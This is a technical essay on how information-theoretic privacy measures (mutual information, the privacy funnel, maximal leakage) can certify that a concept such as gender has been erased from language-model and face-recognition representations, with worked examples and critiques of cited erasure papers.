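# Privacy measures from information theory as certificates of concept erasure

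## What must a certificate of concept erasure show?

Concept erasure means removing one attribute, such as gender or race, from a machine-learning model's internal representations while keeping the other information in them. A language model turns each word, sentence or document into a vector, a long list of numbers, which other programs use to sort job applications, classify messages or search an archive. The vector usually contains much more information than the task needs. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces the field to attempts in 2016 to remove gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. A firm that screens CVs may want gender to play no part in its decisions, and a company that sells vectors may want to protect the people whose texts it processed. Researchers also erase a concept to see how far a model's behaviour depends on it.

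A standard test of concept erasure is to remove gender from representations of short biographies. The Bias in Bios dataset contains about 400,000 biographies from the web, each labeled with gender (recorded as binary) and one of 28 occupations. BERT, an older language model still used as a benchmark in erasure research, turns each biography into a vector of 768 numbers. To find out whether the vector encodes gender, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts gender from the vector, and test it on biographies it has not seen. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, report that a neural-network probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

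They then applied LEACE, an erasure method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved, in *LEACE*, stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. After LEACE, the neural-network probe still scored 98.6%. On GloVe word vectors, its score fell from 100% to 96.3%, with chance at 50%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only linear classifiers, because probes that can draw a curved boundary could still detect gender.

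Later methods do much better. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while its own method brought it close to chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced gender accuracy on the biographies to 54.7%, one point above the share of the more common gender in its version of the data. A second classifier still predicted occupation with 72% accuracy, down from about 80% before erasure. How much the near-chance gender accuracy proves depends on how leakage is defined.

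### Leakage as mutual information

A is the concept, X is the original representation, and Z is the erased representation that the developer releases. They form a chain, A → X → Z. A mechanism, which is a possibly random rule, produces Z from X alone with probabilities P(z|x), so Z can't contain any information about A that X lacks. Privacy researchers had worked with the same chain for years. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014), a user has private data (A), correlated data that the user is willing to share (X), and a distorted version that is released (Z). Because the two problems have the same structure, the privacy measures also apply to erasure.

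The usual measure of leakage starts from entropy, H(A) = −Σ P(a) log P(a), which expresses uncertainty about the concept before anyone sees Z. For a concept with two equally common values it is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats if the logarithm is natural. The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z, averaged over outputs. The difference is the mutual information:

I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z).

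The mutual information I(A;Z) is zero exactly when A and Z are statistically independent, which is how *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure. Makhdoumi and colleagues interpret I(A;Z) using an adversary who assigns a probability to each possible value of the secret A. The adversary's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value, and I(A;Z) is how much seeing Z first reduces that loss on average.

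Mutual information owes its appeal as a guarantee to the data-processing inequality. For any function g,

I(A;g(Z)) ≤ I(A;Z).

Computation on Z can lose information about the concept but cannot add any. A probe is a computation on Z, so an upper bound on I(A;Z) limits the information any probe can extract about the concept, including probes nobody has built. Z is itself computed from X, so I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X), which means erasure cannot increase the information about the concept.

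Mutual information does not account for how hard it is to extract an attribute. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) points out that the relation between a representation and an attribute can be arbitrarily complicated without directly affecting the conditional entropy. If a mechanism encrypted the gender and left the key elsewhere in the same vector, every practical probe might fail, but the mutual information would still be the full bit. A bound on I(A;Z) therefore covers adversaries with unlimited computing power, which is more than some applications require.

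### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe's score does say something about mutual information, but in the wrong direction for erasure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the derivation. Let the probe assign probabilities q(a|z), and let its loss be the average of −log q on the true value. That loss splits into two parts:

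loss = H(A|Z) + (average gap between the true probabilities and the probe's).

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions that is never negative. So the loss is at least H(A|Z), and

I(A;Z) ≥ H(A) − loss.

An experimenter can estimate the right-hand side from test data. The left-hand side exceeds it by the gap, which nobody can compute without knowing the true distribution. A poor score can therefore mean that the representation contains little information about the concept or that the probe fits badly, an ambiguity that *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) traces to the same formula. For example, a probe that always outputs "50%" has a loss of 1 bit on a balanced concept, so it gives a lower bound of zero whatever Z contains.

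Pimentel and colleagues wanted to know how much grammar BERT holds, so a lower bound suited them, and they advised using the strongest probe available. Researchers testing an erasure method have the opposite incentive, because a weak probe makes the method look good. *MANCE* (2026), an erasure paper, states its criterion with proper care, saying that a score near the baseline means the information is "no longer recoverable by this probe".

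The gap is large enough to matter in practice. Simai and colleagues attacked one set of erased tweet vectors with three kinds of probe, trying to recover the writer's dialect, which stands in for race in that data set. Chance was 50.1%. A four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of similar examples, 57.3%. A test that used only the neural network would have found less than half of the nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage over chance. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a similar failure with kernels, functions that let a linear method draw curved boundaries. After gender was erased against one kernel, an adversary with another could recover it.

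A larger sample can also reveal dependence that a smaller one missed. Simai and colleagues tested directly whether dialect and the erased vector were independent, using 20 separate samples at each of several sizes. On the same vectors, the test never rejected independence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but rejected it in 13 of 20 samples with 5,000 tweets each. False alarms alone would account for about one rejection in 20.

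Akbari and colleagues score leakage by the best of several probes, which is better practice than relying on one. This raises the lower bound on leakage but does not give an upper bound. *RESFL* (2025) states in its analysis of adversarial training that an upper bound requires a family of probes that can express any relation, and training that reaches the best probe in that family. An ordinary training run does not show that either condition is met.

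### Strength and checkability

A certificate is a justified upper bound on leakage that holds for every probe. Its value depends on its strength and its checkability. Its strength is which inferences the bound rules out, by which adversaries, and about whom. Its checkability is who can confirm the bound, and from what evidence. The developer may have the mechanism's code and the training data, while an outside auditor may have only a sample of released vectors.

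Strength and ease of checking don't always go together. LEACE is easy to check because it requires the average vector to be the same for every value of the concept, and anyone with labelled vectors can compute averages. It is weak, though, for the reason the biographies showed. A statement that I(A;Z) = 0 is as strong as one could want, but mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, which is why *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids optimising it directly.

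Some theorems in the erasure literature look like certificates but are weaker. Simai and colleagues prove that if Z is independent of the concept, and a decoder given Z and the concept can reconstruct X perfectly, then Z is free of the concept and keeps as much of X as any concept-free representation can. Only the claim about preservation is a real result, because the theorem already assumes that Z is independent of the concept. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to representations that meet these conditions, and that training on finite data may not produce one.

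A certificate must also state which secret it protects, because a sound bound on one secret may not limit what an adversary can learn about another. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) studies models of brain recordings, where a developer might certify that nobody can tell whether a person's record was in the data (membership) or whose recording a vector came from (identity). In a stylised model with added noise, the paper proves that bounds on these two secrets do not limit how well an adversary can infer an attribute of the person.

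### Three kinds of worst case

Every certificate covers the worst case over probes. The measures that privacy researchers have proposed differ in which of three other worst cases they cover.

A certificate should account for adversaries who want to guess some function of the concept rather than the concept itself. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, object to an earlier measure because it considered only guesses at the secret itself. If the concept is nationality, an employer with a grudge against one country may care only whether an applicant comes from there. An upper bound on mutual information also applies to any function f of the concept, since the data-processing inequality gives I(f(A);Z) ≤ I(A;Z), but it does not directly limit the factor by which the adversary's chance of a correct guess can rise.

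Another question is how much any single output reveals. Mutual information averages over everything the mechanism might release, so many harmless outputs can offset a damaging one in the average without protecting the person it exposes. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) therefore measures how much a particular output reveals to an adversary who sees it.

Lastly, I(A;Z) depends on the distribution of the data, including how common each value of the concept is and how it shows up in X, so a figure calculated on web biographies may not hold for hospital records. *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi, 2023) distinguishes context-free measures, such as differential privacy, which ignore how common the secret's values are, from context-aware measures, such as mutual information, which need the distribution or an estimate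 of it. Anyone checking a context-aware certificate therefore has to check the estimate too.

### Two releases with the same mutual information

Two toy mechanisms show how much an average can hide. In both, the concept has two equally common values and, for simplicity, X reveals it completely.

The rare-disclosure release outputs the true value of A with probability 0.01 and a blank otherwise. The uncertainty about A is still 1 bit after a blank and zero after a disclosure, so H(A|Z) = 0.99 bits and I(A;Z) = 0.01 bits.

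The uniform-noise release always outputs a value of A, which is correct with probability 0.559 and flipped otherwise. Whichever value it outputs, the adversary is 55.9% sure of A. The entropy of a 55.9/44.1 split is about 0.990 bits, so I(A;Z) is again about 0.01 bits.

The best possible probe predicts the most likely value of the concept for each output. Its success rate is the probability of that value given the output, averaged over all outputs. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) derives this formula for an adversary of this kind. The success rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 50.5% for rare disclosure and 55.9% for uniform noise.

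| | Rare-disclosure release | Uniform-noise release |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information I(A;Z) | 0.010 bits | 0.010 bits |
| Total variation distance | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Best probe | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Adversary's confidence after the most revealing output | 100% | 55.9% |

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. Here the two distributions are those of Z given A=0 and given A=1. A probe answers "1" when Z falls in some set E. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on A=0 and A=1, is ½ + ½[P(E|A=1) − P(E|A=0)]. The best choice of E makes the bracket equal to the total variation distance, so the best balanced accuracy is exactly one half plus half that distance.

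Balanced accuracy matters when one value of a binary concept is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of people share one value, and the mechanism outputs Z by flipping the true value 30% of the time. The more common value is still the better guess whatever Z is, so the best plain accuracy is 90% with or without Z, even though Z leaks information. But a probe that repeats Z has a balanced accuracy of 70%.

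The two releases also give the highest and lowest error that the best probe can have at 0.01 bits. For each output, let m be the probability of the concept's less likely value given that output. The best probe's error is the average of m, and H(A|Z) is the average of h(m), where h is the entropy of a two-way split. Since h(m) is at least 2m, the error is at most H(A|Z)/2 = 0.495, which rare disclosure attains. Since h is concave, the average of h(m) is at most h of the average m, so the error is at least about 0.441, which uniform noise attains. For a balanced two-valued concept, a certificate of 0.01 bits therefore rules out any probe with accuracy above about 55.9%.

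A limit on the best probe's accuracy does not rule out certainty about particular people. Over 10,000 biographies, rare disclosure would reveal the gender of about 100 people and nothing about the rest. An eraser might behave similarly if it cleaned most texts but missed the few that mention a women's college. Uniform noise would give a faint hint about everyone's gender but reveal no one's with certainty. Uniform noise leaks more when judged by the best probe, but rare disclosure leaks more under measures that take the worst case over outputs.

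## What does the privacy funnel say about removing a concept?

Rare disclosure and uniform noise would both be useless as erasers, because they release nothing except the concept. A real eraser has to keep the rest of the representation, and a low I(A;Z) doesn't ensure that. A mechanism that gives every input the same output leaks nothing, as *MUtE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, points out, but it also destroys the representation. The privacy funnel adds the missing requirement. It is the least leakage that any mechanism can achieve while keeping at least u bits of information about X:

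ε(u) = min I(A;Z), over all mechanisms P(z|x) with I(X;Z) ≥ u.

Here u ranges from 0 to H(X), the entropy of the original representation. The privacy funnel reverses the information bottleneck, an older method that discards as much of X as possible while keeping what X reveals about a second variable. The funnel instead removes as much as possible of what X reveals about the second variable while keeping information about X.

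### Why log-loss?

Makhdoumi and colleagues define leakage as the average reduction in an adversary's expected loss from seeing Z. The adversary chooses a distribution q over the values of A to minimize the expected loss C(a,q), once before seeing Z and again after. If the loss is log-loss, −log q(a), where q(a) is the probability assigned to the true value a, then leakage equals I(A;Z). They also use log-loss to measure utility. The average of −log P(x|z) is H(X|Z), and H(X) is fixed, so an upper bound on this loss is equivalent to a lower bound on I(X;Z).

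Few real adversaries care about log-loss. An employer who wants to reject women pays for wrong guesses, not for badly calibrated probabilities. Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore proved a bound for every cost whose size never exceeds some number L:

average fall in cost ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(A;Z), with I(A;Z) in nats.

For one output z, the proof compares the adversary's old choice of q with the new one under the updated probabilities P(a|z). Under the original probabilities P(a), the new choice cannot beat the old one, which was already optimal. Replacing P(a|z) with P(a) changes the comparison by at most 2L times the sum of the differences |P(a|z) − P(a)|. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The average of this divergence over outputs is I(A;Z).

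The bound is loose. If the adversary's loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, L is 1, and at a leakage of 0.01 bits the bound allows the success rate to rise by about 24 percentage points. The true maximum for a balanced two-valued concept is 5.9 points. To guarantee a rise of at most one point with this theorem, a developer would have to reduce leakage to about 0.00002 bits. However, the theorem holds for any number of concept values, and the developer doesn't need to know what the adversary wants, as long as the loss is bounded.

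### Four words and two bits

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved limits on the funnel from both sides:

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X).

The lower limit follows from splitting what Z reveals about X into two parts. Since Z depends on the concept only through X,

I(X;Z) = I(A;Z) + I(X;Z|A).

The last term is the information Z gives about X when the concept is already known. It cannot exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains given the concept, so any information a mechanism keeps beyond H(X|A) must be about the concept. The upper limit comes from a mechanism that releases X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. This mechanism keeps u bits and leaks u · I(A;X)/H(X), so the best mechanism leaks at most that much.

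Suppose X is one of four equally likely words (king, waiter, queen, waitress) and the concept is gender. Then H(X) is 2 bits. The word fixes the gender, so I(A;X) is 1 bit and H(X|A) is the other. The limits become

max{0, u − 1} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u/2.

With zero leakage, a mechanism can keep at most 1 of the 2 bits. A simple map reaches this limit by giving each male word the same output as one female word. There are two ways to pair them:

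| Word | Gender | Output when paired by role | Output when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | male | 1 | 1 |
| queen | female | 1 | 2 |
| waiter | male | 2 | 2 |
| waitress | female | 2 | 1 |

In both columns, men and women produce each output half the time, so I(A;Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = 1 bit. But only the pairing by role preserves the difference between royalty and restaurant staff. The crossed pairing gives king and waitress the same output, so no program can distinguish them from Z. The funnel measures only how much information about X survives, so a developer who needs Z for a particular task has to add a requirement for it separately.

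A mechanism can keep more than 1 bit if it leaks. For example, releasing the role every time and the true gender half the time keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5, which is exactly the lower limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* mistakenly gives the upper limit, u · I(A;X)/H(X), as the minimum leakage, which would be 0.75 bits here.

How much information a developer can keep depends on how X relates to the concept A. In one example from Calmon and colleagues, X consists of A plus an independent part W, so the mechanism can release W and leak nothing. If A completely determines X, the mechanism leaks as much information about A as it keeps about X. Calmon and colleagues also proved that some information can always survive perfect erasure if X has more possible values than A. The probabilities of X can then shift without changing the probabilities of A, and a mechanism can use these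 shifts to carry information. Language-model vectors easily meet this condition, but it doesn't guarantee that much information survives.

### Why the funnel is hard to compute

Finding ε(u) means searching over all mechanisms, and the constraint on I(X;Z) makes this difficult. Both I(A;Z) and I(X;Z) are convex in the probabilities P(z|x), so averaging the probabilities of two mechanisms gives one whose mutual information is at most the average of theirs. This helps make I(A;Z) small but makes it harder to keep I(X;Z) large. Suppose X has two equally likely values. Copying X keeps 1 bit, and so does swapping the two values, but the average of these mechanisms is a coin toss that keeps no information about X. An algorithm that improves a mechanism step by step can therefore stop at one that is better than all nearby mechanisms but not the best overall.

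Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, showed that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. They start from the famously hard problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique, a set of k points that are all connected to each other. From the graph, they build a joint distribution of A and X for which the lower limit u − H(X|A) is attainable below a certain value of u only if the clique exists. A fast general method for the funnel would therefore find cliques fast. Approximating the funnel to within an error of the order of 1/n², where n is the number of values of X, is also hard. For a million values, that error is about a trillionth of a bit, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast approximations accurate enough for any practical use.

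Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed a greedy method. It starts with Z = X, which keeps everything. At each step it merges the two outputs that reduce I(A;Z) the most when combined, provided that I(X;Z) stays at or above the target. On the four words with a target of 1 bit, it would first merge a male word with a female one and then merge the remaining pair, which is optimal, but the method doesn't guarantee an optimal result in general. They tested it on 1994 US census records, treating age and income as private and releasing a coarsened version of age, gender and education. They also ran it in reverse to find mechanisms that leak as much as possible at each level of utility, because the gap between the two curves indicates how much more a careless choice could leak.

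Later solvers have better convergence theory but still aren't guaranteed to find the best answer. Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, write the objective as the difference of two convex functions, which gives a simple formula for each update. They prove that the updates converge to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and they adapt the method to labelled samples when the distribution is unknown. *A Linearly Convergent Douglas-Rachford Splitting Solver for Markovian Information-Theoretic Optimization Problems* (2022) has a similar local guarantee and reports lower leakage than solvers that merge outputs.

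The problem is simpler when no leakage is allowed. Z must then be independent of A, so P(z|a) must be the same for every value a, which is a linear condition on the mechanism's probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) describes earlier work that found the best mechanism in this case by solving a linear problem.

### Perfect erasure functions

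*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* focuses on zero leakage. Its perfect erasure functions are maps with I(A;Z) = 0 that aim to keep as much of X as possible. The theory assumes that X and Z take finitely many values, which the paper defends for word vectors by noting that English has finitely many words. It also assumes that X has more values than A and that the groups have disjoint supports, meaning that no vector occurs with two different values of the concept. The eraser receives only X, but under this last assumption it can determine the concept from X and use it to decide how to treat each vector.

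The easiest case is when the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, meaning that each group has the same list of probabilities, possibly assigned to its vectors in a different order. The eraser then maps each group one-to-one onto a common set of outputs, matching vectors of equal probability across groups. The outputs have the same distribution in every group, so leakage is zero. The output and the concept together determine X, so the map keeps the full H(X|A). The pairings of the four words are maps of this kind.

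When the lists differ, the eraser chooses a common output distribution Q and maps each group's vectors to outputs at random, in proportions that make the outputs follow Q. To lose as little information as possible, it needs the minimum-entropy coupling, the lowest-entropy joint distribution of a group's vectors and the outputs. Finding this coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. To choose Q, the paper tests each group's own distribution and also uses Bayesian optimisation, a search that models the objective from a small number of trials. A poor coupling or Q reduces utility but not privacy, because the outputs still follow Q in every group.

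Under the paper's assumptions, a random mechanism can always reach the limit of H(X|A). The paper concludes that groups with different lists cannot reach it, but that is true only of deterministic maps. For example, if the two genders are equally common, the two female words are equally likely, and the male words have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, then H(X|A) is 0.906 bits. The best coupling keeps 0.561 bits if Q is the men's distribution and 0.656 if Q is the women's. A mechanism that keeps all 0.906 bits can be built by laying each group's probabilities end to end along a line of length 1 and cutting the line wherever either group has a boundary. The cuts at 0.5 and 0.75 give pieces of length 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Given a word, the mechanism outputs one of the pieces that the word covers, with probability proportional to the piece's length. Each output has the same probability for both genders,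 so the mechanism leaks nothing about gender. It keeps all 0.906 bits because the output and the gender together identify the word.

The same construction works for any finite groups with disjoint supports. It is an instance of the functional representation lemma, which *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* lists among the tools for studying perfect privacy. A developer can attain the lower limit at every value of u by mixing the construction with a blank or with full disclosure of X. So the funnel has an exact answer that is easy to compute when X determines the concept, and the hardness result concerns cases where it doesn't. But like the crossed pairing, the construction may keep the right number of bits and still merge words that a user needs to tell apart.

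### Tests on synthetic and real vectors

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares its method with LEACE, INLP, FaRM, KRaM and the solver by Huang and El Gamal. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and removes the direction that classifier uses. FaRM and KRaM train neural networks with objectives based on how many bits it takes to encode a set of vectors at a given precision.

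The synthetic data were three-dimensional points in two groups, with 10,000 samples per group drawn from separate finite sets. INLP, LEACE and the funnel solver kept a lot of information about X but left the concept readable. FaRM and KRaM removed the concept, but their outputs collapsed into a small region and lost most of their utility. The perfect erasure function removed the concept and reached the utility limit when the groups had equal distributions, whether uniform or Gaussian. With unequal distributions it still removed the concept but fell short of the limit, and Bayesian optimisation recovered only a little of the lost utility.

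On real data, the researchers erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from vectors of online comments. The comment vectors, each with 3,072 numbers, came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, which the paper groups under GPT-4 representations. Both times, the new method leaked much less than all the others. Its utility, measured by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors, was similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and the funnel solver. The researchers also trained a toxicity classifier on the erased comment vectors. With the new method, the classifier's scores depended less on religion than with any other method, and its error rose only slightly.

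Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. On the synthetic data, the zero leakage is a full certificate. The researchers chose the distribution, so anyone with the map can add up the probabilities and confirm that each output is equally likely in every group.

For GloVe and the comments, the true distribution is unknown, so the method estimates it by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every sample and adds the bumps together. The proof then applies to the estimated distribution, and any error in the estimate can make the groups' real outputs differ. The reported leakage gives only a lower bound on that difference, because it comes from a neural-network classifier with a software library's default settings. The experiments are good evidence that the method beats its competitors against that classifier.

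Simai and colleagues avoid estimating densities. A representation that meets the conditions of their theorem has I(X;Z) = H(X|A), the same limit as before. To approach this limit, they train an ordinary encoder and decoder with a penalty on a kernel-based measure of dependence between Z and the concept. Over the whole population, the penalty is zero only if Z and the concept are independent, but they can compute it only on samples during training.

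### Variational funnels on faces

For complex data such as images, researchers usually replace the funnel's terms with variational approximations, which are formulas that contain an extra neural network. The network's imperfections bias the result in a known direction. *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024) applies these approximations to face recognition, where each face is a vector of 512 numbers and the concept is gender or race.

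For utility, a decoder reconstructs X from Z, and its performance gives a lower bound on I(X;Z). That is the useful direction, since the aim is to keep at least a certain amount. For leakage there are two options. One trains a classifier to predict the concept from Z, which gives a lower bound on I(A;Z), like any probe. The other uses the identity

I(A;Z) = I(X;Z) − H(X|A) + H(X|A,Z)

and replaces the last term with the loss of a decoder that sees both Z and the concept. Since that loss can only be too high, the result is an upper bound. But H(X|A) is an unknown constant for face vectors, and the estimate of I(X;Z) relies partly on another trained network. The formula can steer training, because constants don't affect which encoder is best, but it doesn't produce a figure that a developer could publish as a limit on leakage.

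The 2024 paper reports results only for the option with the classifier. In a test on the FairFace dataset, gender was predictable with 93.1% accuracy before the treatment. At the strongest setting, a support vector machine reached only 57.6%, but the estimated mutual information was still 0.367 bits. For a balanced concept, the best probe's error is at most half the remaining entropy, so a leakage of 0.367 bits would allow some probe to reach at least 68%. Either the estimate was too high or the support vector machine missed more than half of the available advantage over guessing. Utility also fell sharply. At a setting where the system wrongly matches 10% of pairs of different people, the share of genuine pairs it correctly matched fell from 99.4% to 43%.

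*Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024), a longer paper by the same researchers, tests both options. With one face-recognition system and 512 numbers in Z, the strongest setting of the classifier option reduced gender accuracy to 60.5% and kept 61% of genuine matches. Although its bound is in the right direction, the upper-bound option erased gender less well in this test. It kept 68% of genuine matches but left gender accuracy at 79.5%, and its estimated leakage was 0.83 bits, about the same as at the weakest setting.

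The longer paper also notes that, by the data-processing inequality, I(A;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) for every attribute A, including ones the developer never thought of. This limit can serve as a certificate because the encoder adds Gaussian noise of known size, which lets someone with access to the encoder calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z) from a formula, apart from the sampling error in averaging over faces. But the bound limits all information about the face, so to certify that Z leaks at most 0.01 bits about gender this way, the developer would have to show that Z keeps at most 0.01 bits about the face in total.

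### Why a point on the funnel is not a certificate

The funnel describes the best possible trade-off, but a certificate has to cover the eraser that a developer releases. An eraser that keeps u bits leaks at least ε(u) and may leak far more. For the four words, a mechanism that outputs only the gender keeps 1 bit and leaks 1 bit, although ε(1) is between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit of Calmon and colleagues applies to the best mechanism and doesn't bound the leakage of others. The lower limit is more useful to an auditor because it can refute a claim. For example, it rules out a company's claim that its erased vectors keep 1.5 of the 2 bits and reveal nothing about gender.

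A developer who reaches the funnel exactly has still controlled only the average leakage. Suppose one mechanism always releases the role (royalty or restaurant staff) and, for 1% of people, the true gender as well. Another always releases the role along with a noisy gender that is right 55.9% of the time. To within rounding, both keep 1.01 bits and leak 0.01, which is optimal. These are the rare-disclosure and uniform-noise releases with a useful bit added. The funnel gives no reason to prefer either, even though only the first reveals anyone's gender with certainty. To distinguish them, a developer needs a different measure of leakage, either in place of mutual information or as an extra constraint on the funnel.

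## What does maximal leakage guarantee?

Maximal leakage replaces log-loss with a simpler test, in which an adversary makes one guess and is either right or wrong. Issa, Wagner and Kamath proposed it in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* for problems in computer security. One of their examples is SSH, a remote login program that sends each keystroke as the user types it. Encryption hides the letters from an eavesdropper but not the pauses between them, which contain clues to the password. The designer can't say exactly how passwords relate to pauses, and may not know whether the eavesdropper wants the password or something else. A developer who releases erased vectors likewise may not know exactly how the vectors relate to the concept, or what an adversary wants to infer from them.

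### The guessing game

The adversary chooses a target U, which can be any function of X with finitely many values, including a random one. A random function of X is a variable that depends partly on X and partly on chance, as a password does on the pauses. Before seeing Z, the adversary does best to guess the most common value of U. After seeing Z, the best guess is the most likely value given that output. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the chance of success can rise:

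L(X→Z) = sup over U of log [ P(best guess of U from Z is right) / max_u P(u) ].

If L(X→Z) is ℓ bits, seeing Z multiplies the adversary's chance of guessing correctly by at most 2^ℓ, whatever the target. At 0.1 bits, for example, an adversary who would be right 10% of the time without Z can be right at most 10.7% of the time with it.

### A formula for the worst target

A direct search over targets is hopeless, because even a two-valued X may need a target with an enormous number of values to come close to the maximum. But Issa and colleagues proved that when X and Z have finitely many values the answer is short:

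L(X→Z) = log Σ_z max_x P(z|x).

The leakage factor is the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability with which any possible input produces that output. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of this factor.

One half of the proof shows that no target can do better. The adversary's chance of success after seeing Z is Σ_z max_u P(u,z). Since U affects Z only through X,

P(u,z) = Σ_x P(u,x) P(z|x) ≤ P(u) · max_x P(z|x).

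The chance of success is therefore at most max_u P(u) times the leakage factor, and dividing by max_u P(u) gives the bound.

The other half constructs a target that reaches the bound. In the earlier example, 90% of people share one value of the concept, and Z flips the true value 30% of the time, which doesn't help anyone guess the concept itself. If X is just the concept, the leakage factor is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Suppose the adversary divides the 90% at random into nine equal groups, keeps the other 10% as a tenth group, and tries to guess a person's group. Without Z, the chance of success is 10%. With Z, the adversary guesses group one when Z shows the common value and group ten when it shows the rare one. Each of these two groups contains 10% of people, and Z is right for 70% of them, so the chance of success is 14%, exactly 1.4 times the chance without Z.

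Issa and colleagues call this "shattering". In general, let p be the probability of the rarest input. The construction splits each input into pieces of probability p, with a smaller piece left over if necessary, and the adversary's target is the piece. Without seeing Z, the adversary guesses correctly with probability p. After seeing an output z, the adversary guesses a full piece of whichever input is most likely to produce z. That piece and z occur together with probability p · max_x P(z|x), so summing over outputs gives a success probability of p times the leakage factor. The same target is the worst one for every mechanism, because the construction uses only the probabilities of the inputs.

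Real attributes can take the place of the random groups. If the concept is nationality and the largest country has nine equally populous regions, a vector with some information about nationality and nothing else still helps an adversary guess someone's home region. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) applies the construction to learned representations to show that some attribute always attains the maximum.

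### Which adversaries does it cover?

Like mutual information, maximal leakage obeys a data-processing inequality, so no probe can extract more than the bound allows. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of values either variable can take. Leakage adds across independent people. If each of 100 people's vectors leaks 0.1 bits, the total is 10 bits, and the chance of guessing all 100 targets correctly can rise by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000.

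The formula depends on which inputs occur, but not on how often. Anyone with the mechanism's definition can therefore calculate L(X→Z) without data, if there are few enough inputs and outputs to go through. However, an input that occurs once in a billion records counts as much as a common one.

Designing a mechanism is also easier with maximal leakage than with the funnel. The leakage factor is convex because it is a sum of maxima of the probabilities P(z|x), so a standard solver can minimize it under any convex constraint, such as a limit on average distortion. The funnel's requirement to keep a given amount of I(X;Z) is not convex, and it would still not be convex if maximal leakage replaced only the funnel's leakage term.

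Issa and colleagues found that the formula stays the same when the adversary makes several guesses, chooses the target after seeing Z, or collects a different non-negative payoff for each combination of guess and truth. When a guess only has to be close to the truth, leakage is never higher than the formula gives. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes a similar result from computer security, where maximizing leakage over every payoff and every prior distribution of the secret gives the same answer as plain guessing under the worst prior. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, consider payoffs that depend on the probability the adversary gave to the true value. Maximal leakage is also an upper bound for these payoffs if they are non-negative.

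That condition excludes some adversaries who can lose. Suppose an employer gains 1 by rejecting a woman, loses 1.2 by rejecting a man, and can also do nothing. With equal numbers of men and women and no other information, doing nothing is best and the gain is zero. After the uniform-noise release, the employer gains about 0.03 on average by rejecting each applicant whom Z marks as a woman. No finite factor bounds this increase, because the gain started at zero.

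### Maximal leakage and mutual information

Maximal leakage is never below mutual information. I(X;Z) is the average of log [P(z|x)/P(z)]. Replacing P(z|x) with its maximum over x cannot decrease this average. Since the logarithm is concave, moving it outside the average cannot decrease the result either, and this gives log Σ_z max_x P(z|x), which is the maximal leakage. So a certificate that bounds maximal leakage also bounds mutual information by the same number of bits.

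The two measures belong to one family, Sibson mutual information, which has a parameter α called its order:

I_α(X;Z) = α/(α−1) · log Σ_z [ Σ_x P(x) P(z|x)^α ]^(1/α).

As α approaches 1, this formula becomes ordinary mutual information. As α grows, the largest P(z|x) dominates the inner sum, and as α goes to infinity the formula becomes maximal leakage.

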